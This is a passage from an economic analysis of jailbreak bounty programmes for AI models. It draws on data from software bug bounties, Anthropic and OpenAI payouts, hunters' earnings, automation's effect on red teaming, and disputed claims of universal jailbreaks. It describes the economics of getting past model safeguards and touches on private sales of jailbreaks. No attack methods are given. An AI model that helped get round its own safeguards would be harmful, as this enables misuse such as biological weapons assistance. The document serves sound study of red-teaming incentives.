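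Poor reports are also less of an obstacle for jailbreaks than for many software flaws, because the developer can automatically run a submitted prompt on its private questions and send only promising answers to an expert. But if firms can train AI on Bugcrowd's decisions, someone could likewise submit many answers about pathogens and use the verdicts to learn which ones are correct. An open programme should therefore accept reports from anyone but give detailed feedback only to people it has vetted.

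A closed programme can offer guaranteed pay, which an open one can't easily afford. If the researcher under an NDA received $5,000 for taking part, she would need a 10% chance of winning $35,000 instead of a 24% chance. Paying this fee to twenty people would cost $100,000 before any bounties. In an open programme, thousands might sign up for the fee.

She might also take the money and do very little. The developer could guard against that by holding back part of the fee until she submitted a record of her attempts. A fee of $8,500 would cover all her costs, and she would in effect be a hired red teamer with a $35,000 bonus for success.

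## What software bug bounties show about raising the reward

Most jailbreak bounties have had too few winners for anyone to measure how participants respond to higher pay. Software bounties pay out far more often, and Google's gives a rare chance to compare the same programme before and after a large increase in rewards.

### Google's higher prices

In July 2024, Google raised the rewards in its main bug bounty, which covers products such as Google.com and YouTube. The top reward rose from $31,337 to $101,010, after more than a decade with little change. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, used the company's internal records to study what happened next. All six authors are affiliated with Google.

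Google sorts flaws into tiers by where they occur. The maximum reward roughly tripled for Tier 0, which covers the places where a flaw could have global impact. Rewards for Tier 3, the lowest tier, stayed the same.

The researchers counted 957 bugs from 487 people between January 2023 and December 2024. They included only bugs that Google's reviewers had classified as vulnerabilities, merged duplicates, and left out bugs from special events or grants for top researchers. For comparison, they used two Google programmes whose rewards had not changed, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. These had received 367 bugs from 199 people.

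After the increase, the main programme received an average of 48.3 bugs a month, up 37% from 35.4. The comparison programmes went from 14.9 to 16.5, a change small enough to be due to chance.

The rise of about 13 bugs a month has a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 22. But comparing averages can mislead if the number of bugs was already growing, so Wang and colleagues also fitted one straight line to the months before July and another to the months after. They looked for a sudden jump between the lines. They also looked for a steeper slope in the second line, since a researcher who starts searching in July may need weeks or months to find anything. They estimated a jump of 13 bugs and a slope that added 3.7 more bugs each month, but both confidence intervals included zero. A Chow test, which checks whether two lines describe the data better than one, did find a break in July, but it can't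 show that the rewards caused it.

Google also moved its cloud products into a separate bounty with similar rewards in October 2024, and the announcement may have attracted researchers by itself. Wang and colleagues counted the two programmes as one in their main analysis. When they removed all cloud bugs, which had made up about 40% of the earlier total, the overall increase disappeared. The number of top-tier bugs still rose, as did the number of "high-merit" reports, which reviewers had marked as exceptionally good. A large grant in December had drawn leading researchers away from the non-cloud programme, so this check may understate the effect on the total.

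The evidence is therefore fairly good that Google received more of the flaws it most wanted, and weak that it received more flaws overall.

### How strong the response was

The elasticity of supply is the percentage change in the number of bugs divided by the percentage change in the reward. Google's average payment per bug rose from $1,507 to $4,175, or 177%, while the number of bugs rose 37%. Dividing 37 by 177 gives an elasticity of about 0.21, so doubling the reward would bring in roughly a fifth more bugs.

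Wang and colleagues found much larger values for some kinds of bug. They have revised two of their estimates since the paper's first version.

| Bugs | Elasticity, first version | 95% confidence interval, first version | Elasticity, current version |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.45 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.65 | 0.24 |
| High merit | 2.16 | 0.70 to 9.00 | 1.34 |
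| Tier 0 | 7.24 | 2.20 to 32.44 | 7.24 |

The top-tier figure comes from very few bugs. The monthly averages of 0.33 and 3.33 correspond to six Tier 0 bugs in the 18 months before the increase and 20 in the six months after it. If researchers had found three more Tier 0 bugs in the earlier period, at the same average payment, the elasticity would have been about 4.6.

Severity describes the attack and tier describes the affected product, so a severe flaw in a minor product isn't top-tier. Google raised its rewards most for the top tier, and researchers responded most strongly there.

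The average payment is an imperfect measure of price because it depends on which bugs people find as well as on what Google offers. It rose by 76% in the comparison programmes, although their price lists had not changed. Part of the 177% rise in the main programme must likewise come from the larger share of expensive bugs. The price for a given bug probably rose by less than 177%, which would make the true response somewhat stronger than 0.21.

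The top-tier column in Google's old price list was for applications that let an attacker take over a Google account, while the new list's is for Tier 0 domains and flaws with global impact. If reviewers applied the labels even slightly differently after July, some of the growth in that tier could also be due to classification.

Google's total payments for these bugs rose from about $53,000 a month to about $202,000. The increase works out to around $11,500 for each of the 13 additional bugs, nearly eight times the old average payment. The extra spending may still be worthwhile, though it would be a poor bargain if all bugs were alike. The increase included about three more top-tier bugs a month, and one flaw with global impact could easily cost Google more than the whole programme.

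### Who found the additional bugs

Wang and colleagues separated veterans, who had submitted something before the increase, from newcomers, who made their first submission after it. Some veterans leave every year, so the researchers compared each six-month period with earlier ones.

After July, veterans found about their usual share of all bugs, but they found more top-tier and high-merit bugs than before. The share of all bugs in Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google products, fell by about half. Both changes fit a shift of effort towards harder and better-paid targets. Rewards for Tier 2 had also risen, so the difference in pay between the top tier and Tier 2 seems to have been what mattered.

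Newcomers accounted for much of the growth in the total, although the number joining each month barely changed. Most newcomers never find a valid bug, and the number who did grew only a little. The growth from newcomers came from a small group of very productive people. Few of them had moved from the comparison programmes, where they would have been working on different software.

Two or three exceptional new participants barely change the total but can greatly increase the number of serious findings. A developer that counted registrations after raising its reward could therefore wrongly conclude that the increase had failed.

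Wang and colleagues also distinguish professional researchers, who live on bounties and can move to whichever target pays best, from incidental ones, who come across flaws while doing other work. An incidental researcher will probably report a flaw for $1,500 as readily as for $4,000, and a higher reward won't make her come across more of them. If most participants are incidental, the average response to a higher reward will be weak even when professionals respond strongly.

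Professionals are a minority of bounty hunters. In an older HackerOne survey of nearly 1,700 researchers, described in Dark Reading's *You Break It, They Buy It*, about 14% earned at least 90% of their income from bounties, and about 3% earned $100,000 or more a year. According to Oyama and colleagues, the founder of curl observed before closing his bounty that lower rewards put off some skilled professionals.

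### Smaller bounties and duplicate reports

HackerOne's customers usually pay much less than Google. Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, studied more than five years of the platform's private data, with over 50,000 valid reports. The median bounty was $367, and the median company received four valid reports a month.

Sridhar and Ng estimated how the number of reports changed with the bounty while controlling for factors such as a company's size, industry and speed in fixing flaws. In their main models, doubling the bounty adds only about half a report a month. For a company receiving four reports a month, that is an elasticity of between 0.1 and 0.2. They conclude that most researchers have strong motives other than money, so even companies with small budgets can benefit from a bounty.

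They think the true elasticity is probably higher, because their data didn't include the severity of each flaw. Severe flaws earn higher bounties but are harder to find, so a month with a high average bounty may have few reports because the flaws were severe. HackerOne's programme managers told them that the best researchers care most about the size of the bounty and beginners care least, which fits what happened at Google four years after the data ends.

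The Covid-19 pandemic provides evidence about what happens when more people join a bounty platform without a rise in rewards. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) studied the platform Bugcrowd. The study's data covers March to May of each year from 2017 to 2021, according to a summary published by CEPR, a network of economists. In 2020 many security researchers lost their jobs or went on leave, which left them with fewer other ways to spend their time and earn money. Zrahia and colleagues report that the supply of work on the platform rose sharply. But according to Oyama and colleagues, duplicates of valid findings increased disproportionately, which reduced the reward an honest researcher could expect.

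An invented example shows how more searching can produce either duplicates or new flaws. Suppose a product has 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones. Each researcher has a 10% chance of finding each easy flaw and a 1% chance of finding each hard one. The company pays only the first person to report each flaw.

| Flaws | Researchers | Valid reports | Different flaws found | Share of reports paid |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
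| Easy | 20 | 40 | 17.6 | 44% |
| Easy | 40 | 80 | 19.7 | 25% |
| Hard | 20 | 4 | 3.6 | 91% |
| Hard | 40 | 8 | 6.6 | 83% |

Doubling the number of researchers from 20 to 40 increases the number of easy flaws found by only 12%, because the first 20 find most of them, but it increases the number of hard flaws found by 82%. If the company also doubled the reward, each researcher's expected income from easy flaws would rise by only 12%, because duplicates would offset nearly all of the increase in the reward.

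The findings from the three platforms are therefore compatible. HackerOne's low elasticity applies to a market of mostly modest flaws and small payments. The pandemic brought more people to Bugcrowd but gave them no particular reason to look for harder flaws, so many found the same ones. Google offered much more for the hardest targets and attracted the people most able to reach them. Google's overall elasticity is low, close to HackerOne's, and its high elasticity for top-tier bugs applies to a small part of the total.

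A higher reward can keep producing reports only up to a point. Sridhar and Ng found that older programmes received fewer reports after controlling for other factors, presumably because researchers had already found the easier flaws. At Google, top-tier and high-merit bugs seemed to decline late in 2025, even though the total was still growing. Better AI tools and higher rewards at other companies make the 2025 figures hard to interpret, but Google may have been running out of top-tier flaws that people could find.

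### What OpenAI pays for different flaws

OpenAI says its security bounty originally paid between $200 and $20,000. The company raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025 (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*). On 2 November 2026 it raised the rewards for less exceptional flaws and added bonuses.

The base reward for a critical flaw in a core product, such as ChatGPT, now goes up to $30,000, and the maximum for an exceptional flaw is still $100,000. Pogorelec reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average.

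Bonuses multiply the base reward. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the calculation for the largest base reward, $100,000. The reward rises by 30% for a bug in a recently launched feature, by 15% for a high-quality report, and by a further amount for a researcher in the highest of five loyalty tiers, for a total of $171,925. The loyalty bonus must also be 15%, since $100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925. A newcomer with an equally good report on an older feature would get $115,000.

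OpenAI gave the $171,925 as an example and had not paid it to anyone, as Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* points out. In another OpenAI example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577, which is the $30,000 base with the same three bonuses.

OpenAI's biology bounty pays $50,000 for a universal jailbreak. The headline security reward is more than three times as large, but it applies only to exceptional flaws. The table compares the base rewards. Its last column shows the minimum chance of payment that would justify 80 hours of work at $100 an hour, ignoring other costs and benefits.

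| Finding | Base reward | With all three bonuses | Chance needed for 80 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exceptional security flaw | up to $100,000 | up to $171,925 | 8% |
| Critical flaw in a core product | up to $30,000 | up to $51,577 | 27% |
| Universal biology jailbreak | $50,000 | – | 16% |
| Safety flaw in an agent | up to $7,500 | – | over 100% |

A biology jailbreak thus pays more than the base reward for an ordinary critical flaw and about the same as an ordinary critical flaw with every bonus. Whether OpenAI undervalues it depends on whether it is more like an ordinary critical flaw or an exceptional one. A method that reliably extracts help with biological weapons seems closer to exceptional in the harm it could do, although it is less certain that anyone would use it successfully.

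OpenAI has practical reasons to pay more for an exceptional security flaw than for a biology jailbreak. A stolen database would expose the company itself to lost customers and legal claims, and engineers can usually remove a security flaw completely. Neither reason applies as strongly to a biology jailbreak.

Competition from other buyers could also matter. Brokers who resell software exploits tend to offer far more than bounties, though Wang and colleagues note that brokers want only a narrow selection of flaws. Researchers don't always take the higher offer. A policy expert told the security news site CyberScoop that sellers get no public credit and often work in a legal grey area. Still, when other buyers want a company's flaws, researchers may sell to them if the company pays too little.

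A biology jailbreak has no comparable open market. Someone might sell one privately, but few researchers would know how to find a buyer or want to deal with one. OpenAI can therefore pay less without losing many findings to brokers. It still has to compete with other uses of the researcher's time, including looking for a ChatGPT flaw worth $30,000.

The security programme also gives researchers less reason to hold back a report until rewards rise. OpenAI applies the new ranges to reports still awaiting payment, and it pays the difference on bounties awarded in the previous 30 days that would now be larger. A researcher who expects the next increase in six months may still prefer to wait.

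### Applying the results to jailbreaks

Google's overall and top-tier elasticities would give very different forecasts if they applied to jailbreaks. Suppose a biology bounty normally brings in one universal jailbreak a year and the developer doubles the reward. At the overall elasticity, the developer could expect 1.2 a year. At the top-tier elasticity, it could expect 8.2, or 3.2 at the lower end of the confidence interval. The calculation doesn't work for a programme that has never received a universal jailbreak, because any percentage increase on zero is still zero.

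A universal jailbreak is difficult, valuable and rare, like a top-tier flaw, which suggests that the higher estimates are more relevant. But some of Google's growth seems to have come from veterans who switched from looking for ordinary flaws to looking for exceptional ones. They already had accounts, knew the products and had been working on them for pay. OpenAI's biology programme offers only discretionary awards below its one fixed reward, so it has no similar group of paid participants to redirect, and more of the extra effort would have to come from elsewhere.

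It could come from people who attack other developers' models. Jailbreaking skills and many of the attacks themselves seem to transfer quite easily between chatbots. That should make jailbreakers more responsive to a single developer's reward than security researchers are, since they can switch to a developer that pays more without learning a new system. Very few people switched between Google's programmes, which each cover different software.

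Because researchers can switch programs easily, a developer that raises its rewards may also draw them away from other developers. As far as Wang and colleagues know, no major rival raised its rewards during the period they studied, so Google became more attractive relative to the others. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all doubled their payments for jailbreaks, each would probably see a smaller response than if it had acted alone. Total effort would grow only if participants worked longer or new people joined. A developer that cares about its own model might not mind taking researchers from a competitor, but the public benefits much less from that than from having more people searching.

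There may be too few experts for a higher reward to produce many more valid reports. Sridhar and Ng cite a finding that the top 7% of hackers on HackerOne submit nearly 40% of valid reports. Gray Swan's injection contest was even more concentrated, with about 11% of participants responsible for 88% of successes. If 50 people do most of the useful work and are already busy, a higher reward will mainly change which model they attack. Over time it could persuade others to learn, though HackerOne's chief executive told Sridhar and Ng that hackers need at least two or three years to earn a strong reputation.

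Entry rules could also block the people a higher reward is meant to attract. Google's bounty is open to anyone, and its most valuable new participants had no history with the programme. A developer that raises its reward but still selects applicants by their jailbreaking record may turn such people away and then conclude that a higher reward doesn't help.

Participants also need to believe that they can win. Google publishes a detailed table of flaws and rewards, although the average payment for a top-tier bug after the increase was about $16,600, far below the maximum. A jailbreak hunter working with a secret rubric knows less about what will earn a reward. If she thinks her chance of payment is 2%, raising the reward from $25,000 to $50,000 adds only $500 to her expected pay. Clearer rules that raised the chance to 4% would add the same amount with the reward still at $25,000, and would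 cost the developer nothing until somebody won.

OpenAI ran a small version of Google's experiment when it doubled the reward for GPT-5.5 partway through the test. The model and questions stayed the same, so the company could compare how many hours people worked and how many answers they extracted before and after the change. But only 18 days remained, and Google's experience suggests that researchers need longer to turn extra effort into findings. A developer could learn more by keeping the questions fixed for six months and raising the reward halfway through, then publishing the number of active participants, their hours and their partial successes. Partial successes can show a response to the higher reward even if nobody finds a universal jailbreak.

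## Who takes part at present payouts, and who stays away

Anthropic has published the payouts and the estimated hours participants worked for two of its jailbreak programmes. These figures give a rough hourly rate.

### What an hour has earned

| Programme | Paid | Estimated hours | Average per hour |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Closed programme, 2024 | $95,000 | 4,720 | $20 |
| Public challenge, February 2025 | $55,000 | 3,700 | $15 |

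The 2024 average was about $13 to $29 an hour, based on the 90% confidence interval for hours worked. If participants overstated their hours, as Sharma and colleagues think they may have, the true rate was higher. The average wasn't low simply because complete beginners took part, since most of the people Anthropic invited said they had jailbroken models before, and some were full-time bounty hunters.

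The February figure is less reliable because its totals may leave out the last day's work. The Decoder (2025) quoted Anthropic's Jan Leike giving totals of about 3,700 hours and 300,000 messages on 9 February, a day before the challenge closed, and Anthropic repeated both in its final results. Anthropic had also promised only $30,000 of the money in advance, which comes to about $8 an hour.

Hardly anyone earned close to these averages. Four entries won all the money in February, and more than 330 participants earned nothing. If the two members of the team that won $20,000 split it equally and worked 50 hours each (an invented figure), they each made $200 an hour.

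The gap is just as wide in a later Anthropic bounty, on the safeguards for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a follow-up paper, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate that participants spent 1,736 hours on it. Participants found one serious jailbreak, which the paper defines as one that answers more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Its finder needed 30 hours. If that jailbreak had earned $35,000, the top of Anthropic's current scale, its finder would have made almost $1,200 an hour, while participants as a whole would have averaged about $20.

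For a strong jailbreaker deciding whether to enter, her own record is therefore a much better guide than the average. A beginner can expect to earn less than $20 an hour, and most likely nothing.

### What the same time could earn elsewhere

At $20 an hour, a full working year of 2,000 hours brings in $40,000, with no sick pay and no guarantee of any payment. Employers in rich countries can easily offer more to someone with security skills. But many bounty hunters live elsewhere. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023), in *Bug Hunters’ Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*, surveyed 159 bug hunters, most of whom they contacted because of bugs published in early 2020. About 40% lived in South Asia and 14% in North America. An hourly rate of $20 could be good pay for a student in India even if it is a poor wage for a red teamer in California.

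Of the 115 respondents who gave their income from bounties, 78% earned less than $30,000 a year and 12 earned $75,000 or more. A little over half of all respondents spent less than ten hours a week on bounty work. The published figures don't link income to hours, but a hunter who made $15,000 from ten hours a week over 48 weeks would earn about $31 an hour, and one who made $75,000 from 30 hours a week over the same period would earn about $52.

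Both rates are above Anthropic's averages, but the comparison favours software because most of these hunters had already published a valid bug, whereas the jailbreak averages include everyone who tried and failed. The median bounty on HackerOne, which was $367 in the data that Sridhar and Ng studied, may be a fairer comparison. At that price, a hunter who can find and report a typical software flaw in less than about 18 hours earns more per hour than the average participant in Anthropic's 2024 programme. A skilled hunter can probably do that, and has thousands of programmes to choose from.

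At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the 4,720 hours of red teaming in Anthropic's 2024 programme would have cost $472,000, about five times what the company paid. Anthropic could have hired fewer and better people for fewer hours, so it may not have saved the difference. But the participants worked for a rate few contractors would accept, knowing they might get nothing.

Some people will give up a lot of money to avoid uncertain income. One hunter interviewed by Akgul and colleagues reported being able to earn more than $150,000 a year from bounties but found the irregular payments a problem. Four of the 24 interviewees kept a full-time job for financial stability, and five said uncertainty stopped them from hunting full time.

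A private sale is harder to compare with a bounty, even when a buyer names a price, because the sale may fall through. Suppose a researcher has an 80% chance that a developer will accept her jailbreak and pay $50,000, so her expected payout is $40,000. A private buyer offers $100,000, but she thinks there is only a 30% chance that the sale will go through before a fix makes the jailbreak useless. Her expected payout from that offer is $30,000, before she accounts for legal risk. The price an exploit broker advertises is the most it will pay for whatever it chooses to buy, so it is a poor guide to what an ordinary seller receives.

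The Decoder predicted in 2025 that universal jailbreaks would become more valuable as models became more capable, and that language models might develop a security market like the one for operating systems. The prediction is plausible but doesn't include a price. Bounty results and surveys of bug hunters don't include what private buyers pay for jailbreaks either, so they can't show whether $50,000 is above or below the going rate.

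### What bug hunters say they want

Money is the most important benefit of bug hunting according to Akgul and colleagues, though not by much. They first asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their decisions, then had the larger group of 159 rate the resulting 54 factors. From the ratings they estimated a "worth" for each factor, which predicts how often a hunter would rate one above another:

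chance of rating A above B = worth of A / (worth of A + worth of B)

| Benefit | Worth | Chance that money rates higher |
|---|---:|---:|
| Money | 0.191 | – |
| Learning | 0.170 | 53% |
| Enjoyment | 0.140 | 58% |
| Legal safe harbour | 0.118 | 62% |
| Career opportunities | 0.091 | 68% |
| Reputation | 0.048 | 80% |
| Merchandise and other gifts | 0.013 | 94% |

Six of the 24 interviewees said they wouldn't consider a programme without a legal safe harbour, which is a company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules.

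The low score for reputation is surprising, especially since the researchers recruited mainly from people who had published their findings. It suggests that losing recognition under an NDA matters less to most hunters than one might expect, though it matters more to academics who need publications and people who make a living from being well-known jailbreakers.

Secrecy may do more harm by making it difficult for newcomers to learn than by putting off current hunters. Eighteen interviewees said they learned by reading other people's published reports. Yet hunters give little weight to a programme's willingness to publish when choosing where to work (a worth of 0.027, compared with 0.120 for the reward). A developer that keeps every jailbreak secret therefore loses few participants today. If all developers do the same, newcomers have much less to learn from, and every developer has fewer skilled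 people to recruit later.

Hunters choosing between programmes ranked scope (0.156) above the reward. Most interviewees preferred a wide scope because a larger target should contain more bugs. Biology bounties are about as narrow as a programme can be, with a handful of questions on one or a few models. A hunter who prefers a wide scope will look elsewhere, and doubling the prize doesn't widen the scope.

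The worst problems hunters reported were slow or missing replies and disappointing decisions about their reports. Sixteen interviewees had disagreed with a company's assessment of a bug, and two said they might not report a potential flaw at all, to avoid an argument about scope. Some of these complaints are bound to come from people with weak reports, but other evidence also suggests that assessments vary. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025), a study of why companies reject bounty reports, found preliminary signs that nearly identical reports can get different outcomes and that reporters with better reputations do slightly better. Reputation's effect may be larger for jailbreaks, where the grader has more to judge and the researcher often can't see the rubric. A newcomer would then be less likely to be paid than a veteran with the same finding.

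As Akgul and colleagues acknowledge, these surveys missed people who wanted to take part but couldn't. The surveys also concern software, and the main one predates jailbreak bounties. A survey of people who considered a jailbreak bounty and decided against it would be more useful than another survey of participants.

### Fewer people who can do it

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks fewer people are able and willing to attack leading models because the work has become harder. He told Kahn that in the company's first contest, participants broke some open models within minutes. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but a clever participant could usually break them within about a day. Since then, developers have strengthened their models, and attacks on agents take more technical skill to set up.

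About 15,000 people joined Gray Swan's channel on the chat service Discord, and Fredrikson says the number hasn't fallen, although it would have without a lot of work to keep people interested. Kahn doesn't report how many of them are capable red teamers. Fredrikson has some interest in describing skilled red teamers as scarce because he sells their services, but his account fits the results of Gray Swan's injection contest, in which 50 people produced most of the successes.

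Anthropic's bounties also suggest that jailbreaks are getting harder to find. Participants made 695,000 attempts on an older version of its classifiers and found 13 serious jailbreaks, or one for every 53,000 attempts. On the version for Claude Sonnet 4.5, participants made about 198,000 attempts and found one. The fourfold difference is only a rough guide, because the second rate is based on a single jailbreak and Anthropic had changed the questions and payment rules in between.

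An entrant with a 20% chance of success who values her time at $100 an hour needs $500 of prize money for every hour she expects to spend. She needs $4,000 for an eight-hour attack, $15,000 for 30 hours and $50,000 for 100 hours. One participant in Anthropic's bounties reported spending 100 hours on a jailbreak that got answers to every question in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. On the older classifiers, the four jailbreaks that met this standard took an average of 27 hours. These are the times of people who succeeded, and someone planning an attack must also allow for spending as long and finding nothing.

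More money can bring back skilled people who have lost interest, but it can't immediately help someone who has never attacked an agent. Gray Swan has added certificates, beginners' challenges between contests, and a route into paid testing for the best performers. Bug hunters rate learning highly, so these additions may enlarge the pool more than spending the same money on first prizes, though they will take longer to do so.

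### A jailbreak kept from publication

A skilled person may also find a jailbreak and not publish it. In July 2026 the pseudonymous jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator announced that he had a universal jailbreak and would not publish it. Pliny is well known in the field, and Sharma and colleagues cite his "God-Mode" attack as an example of a universal jailbreak. His July claim remains unconfirmed, and outsiders can't test it without seeing the method.

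In June, Pliny claimed to have got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch. Anthropic replied that the examples he had posted did not prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026). Both claims call for caution because each side has a reputation to protect, and either could be right about what the examples showed.

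Jailbreakers and developers may also mean different things by a jailbreak. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, noted in June that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos. Anthropic described the jailbreak that had led to the US government's intervention as potential, narrow and non-universal. A bounty pays according to the developer's definition, so a jailbreaker who expects the developer not to count their finding has less reason to apply.

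Pliny's July claim, even if true, doesn't show that the bounties were too small for him. He could have withheld the method from the public and reported it to the developer. The method might have concerned a model or subject that no bounty covered. He might have wanted to keep using it, or thought it too dangerous to share. Someone with a large following can also gain attention by announcing a jailbreak without revealing the method. Few ordinary bug hunters have that benefit, and an NDA could take it away.

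### When software does the searching

Automated tools could make the existing rewards more attractive by reducing the hours an attack takes. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,674 people on Crucible, a free platform where anyone can practise attacking language models. People who used automation at some point on a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand. Participants used automation in only about 5% of cases.

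The difference probably overstates how much a particular person would gain by automating. Mulla and colleagues classified sessions with ten or fewer requests as manual and those with more than 1,000 as automated. A visitor who tried three prompts and left therefore counts as a manual failure, while anyone who sent thousands of requests had persisted. People who can program an attack may also be better at attacking by hand. On some challenges that required creative reasoning, successful manual attackers were faster than successful automated ones.

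Suppose a tool reduces an 80-hour search to 20 hours of human work and $1,000 of computing. At $100 an hour, the total cost falls from $8,000 to $3,000. For a $50,000 reward, the chance of payment needed to break even falls from 16% to 6%, so many people who would have stayed away should now enter.

The tool benefits each entrant less if everyone has it. When ten equally able entrants compete to be first, each has a 6% chance of winning only if there is a 60% chance that at least one of them succeeds. If the tool makes the search cheaper but leaves the group's chance at 30%, each entrant has a 3% chance and can expect to win an average of $1,500 for $3,000 of work and computing. To make entering worthwhile, the developer would have to pay every successful finder, raise the prize or admit fewer people.

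Automation also makes hourly pay harder to measure. For the 2024 programme, Sharma and colleagues estimated working time from the periods when each person sent queries. Removing traffic that was probably too fast for a human changed the estimate by less than 150 hours, so automation had little effect on the $20 average. In a programme where people leave software running overnight, the same method could count many hours when nobody was working.

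Automated tools don't make every attack easy. Experts outside Anthropic's bounty found universal jailbreaks of one of its intermediate classifier systems, but Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort as well as automated tools. In software, too, it is still unclear how much AI helps people find the most valuable flaws. Wang and colleagues point out that their study of Google's higher rewards covers human effort in 2024, before today's AI bug-hunting tools were available. If those tools have reduced the effort needed to look for hard flaws, hunters may now respond more strongly to a higher reward than they did then.

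### Whom a larger reward could move

Hobbyists already take part for very little money. People attacked Anthropic's public challenge before it had a prize. On Crucible, one of the hardest challenges received about a quarter of all attempts, even though only 0.03% of its attempts succeeded. Hard challenges need more attempts, but participants chose to keep trying. A larger reward might persuade hobbyists to spend more time, up to a point. A hobbyist with less than ten hours a week needs more than eight weeks for an 80-hour search, but someone who joined OpenAI's GPT-5.5 round on the last possible day had five weeks. A longer deadline would help such a person more than a larger prize.

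Professional bounty hunters are the most likely to respond to changes in payouts, because they can move to whatever pays best, but they differ in which payments attract them. Three of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees specialised in severe bugs and cared about large rewards for them, while three others looked mainly at the payments for minor and moderate bugs because they didn't expect to find anything critical. Raising a biology bounty from $50,000 to $100,000 should interest the specialists, while the others would respond better to a published price for partial success.

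Companies are harder to attract. The organisers of an open hacking contest for AI agents, described in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025), invited nine startups that build AI for attacking computer systems. They expected the startups to want the publicity, but none accepted and most didn't reply. The organisers suspect that these companies either already had customers and didn't need to prove themselves in public, or got their credibility from sources such as bug bounty rankings. One startup they hadn't invited asked to join.

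Present payouts give a company little financial reason to take part. If it puts two employees on a jailbreak bounty for two weeks, at a cost of $100 an hour each, it spends $16,000 and needs a 46% chance of winning $35,000 to break even. It may also have to hand over techniques that it sells to clients. Some corporate researchers look for jailbreaks anyway because their employer uses or distributes the model. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest commercial partners when its researchers tested Fable 5, and a bounty would hardly have affected their decision.

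There is less evidence about criminals than about any other group. A criminal who reports a jailbreak gives up any further earnings from it once the developer fixes it, and he is unlikely to want to go through the application and NDA that the leading biology programmes require. A larger reward is more likely to persuade someone who has found a jailbreak but hasn't decided what to do with it. How programmes treat such people also matters. One of Akgul and colleagues' interviewees said that exploiting bugs became more tempting when bounty programmes were frustrating.

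Current bounties are too small to attract a state's own attackers. Five specialists each working 160 hours a month at $100 an hour cost $80,000 a month, more than any current biology bounty pays, and a government that wants to use a jailbreak has a strong reason to keep it secret. Governments also employ people to find jailbreaks so that developers can fix them. The British institute AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol within hours, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy. AISI's staff earn a salary whether or not they find anything, and they may have better access to the model than bounty hunters.

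## What an unclaimed reward shows about stronger attackers

A developer may want to present an unclaimed reward as evidence of security. The economic argument for this comes from software. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's cost to break as the lowest expected cost at which anyone could find and exploit a flaw in it. A single expert who can do this cheaply therefore sets the figure, however many other people fail.

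Schechter took the idea from cryptography. A system that costs at least $1,000 to break is strong enough to protect $100 from a thief, as long as the thief can't spread the cost over ten or more thefts. That condition matters for universal jailbreaks, because an attacker can reuse them on many requests and pass them on to others.

### How a reward becomes a measurement

Schechter proposes that a company offer a fixed sum for every distinct flaw, repair each one and keep paying until the reports stop. Anyone who thinks she can find another flaw for less than the reward has a reason to try. If nobody succeeds, the company can claim that breaking its system costs at least as much as the reward. The security company RSA had offered up to $200,000 for breaking the keys in its encryption system, a sum Schechter describes as a reassuring lower bound.

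Schechter assumes that if a researcher sells a working exploit for $5,000, a criminal could have bought it from her for the same price, so a paid report sets an upper bound on the exploit's price. This is doubtful for jailbreaks, because someone who sells a biology jailbreak to Anthropic for $5,000 might refuse to sell it to a terrorist at any price. The sale still shows that at least one person thought $5,000 was enough for the work.

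A high fixed reward can make a company overpay for flaws that cost little to find. Schechter therefore suggests starting low and raising the reward until someone claims it. Suppose the two best researchers could find the same flaw, one at a cost of $40,000 and the other at $70,000. The first would like to wait for a bigger reward, but once it passes $70,000, the second has a reason to start looking. The first should therefore claim it before then, at a price between the two costs. In *How to Buy Better Testing* (2002), Schechter treats this market price as the measure of quality.

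Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, points out that this is a Dutch auction in reverse, with one buyer and many possible sellers. In his example, a company offers $100 for flaws in an unreleased product, raises the reward by a dollar an hour and resets it after each report. (His text gives the rate as a dollar a day, but his totals assume a dollar an hour.) After 14 days without a report, the reward stands at $436 and the company releases the product. It then restarts the reward at $250 and, after 32 more days without a report, advertises an unclaimed reward of $1,018.

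Ozment cautions that the unclaimed sum only approximates the cost to break, because a seller also wants compensation for risk and paperwork. The sum is also meaningful only if enough capable people know about the reward and can compete for it. A small reward may attract nobody, because testers must spend time learning the product even if they never find a flaw.

Researchers must also trust the company to pay. Anyone can check an answer to RSA's challenge to factor large numbers by multiplying, but a jailbreak bounty depends on the developer's private rubric. Even a researcher who could win the reward may leave it unclaimed if she has a better use for her time or her jailbreak.

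OpenAI's biology bounty only partly meets these conditions. It admits selected applicants, and its secrecy terms keep outsiders from knowing whether the reward is unclaimed. Schechter's lower bound also depends on paying for every flaw. If OpenAI still pays the main reward only to the first finder, a lack of reports after that reward is won therefore shows very little about the repaired model.

### What $50,000 can buy

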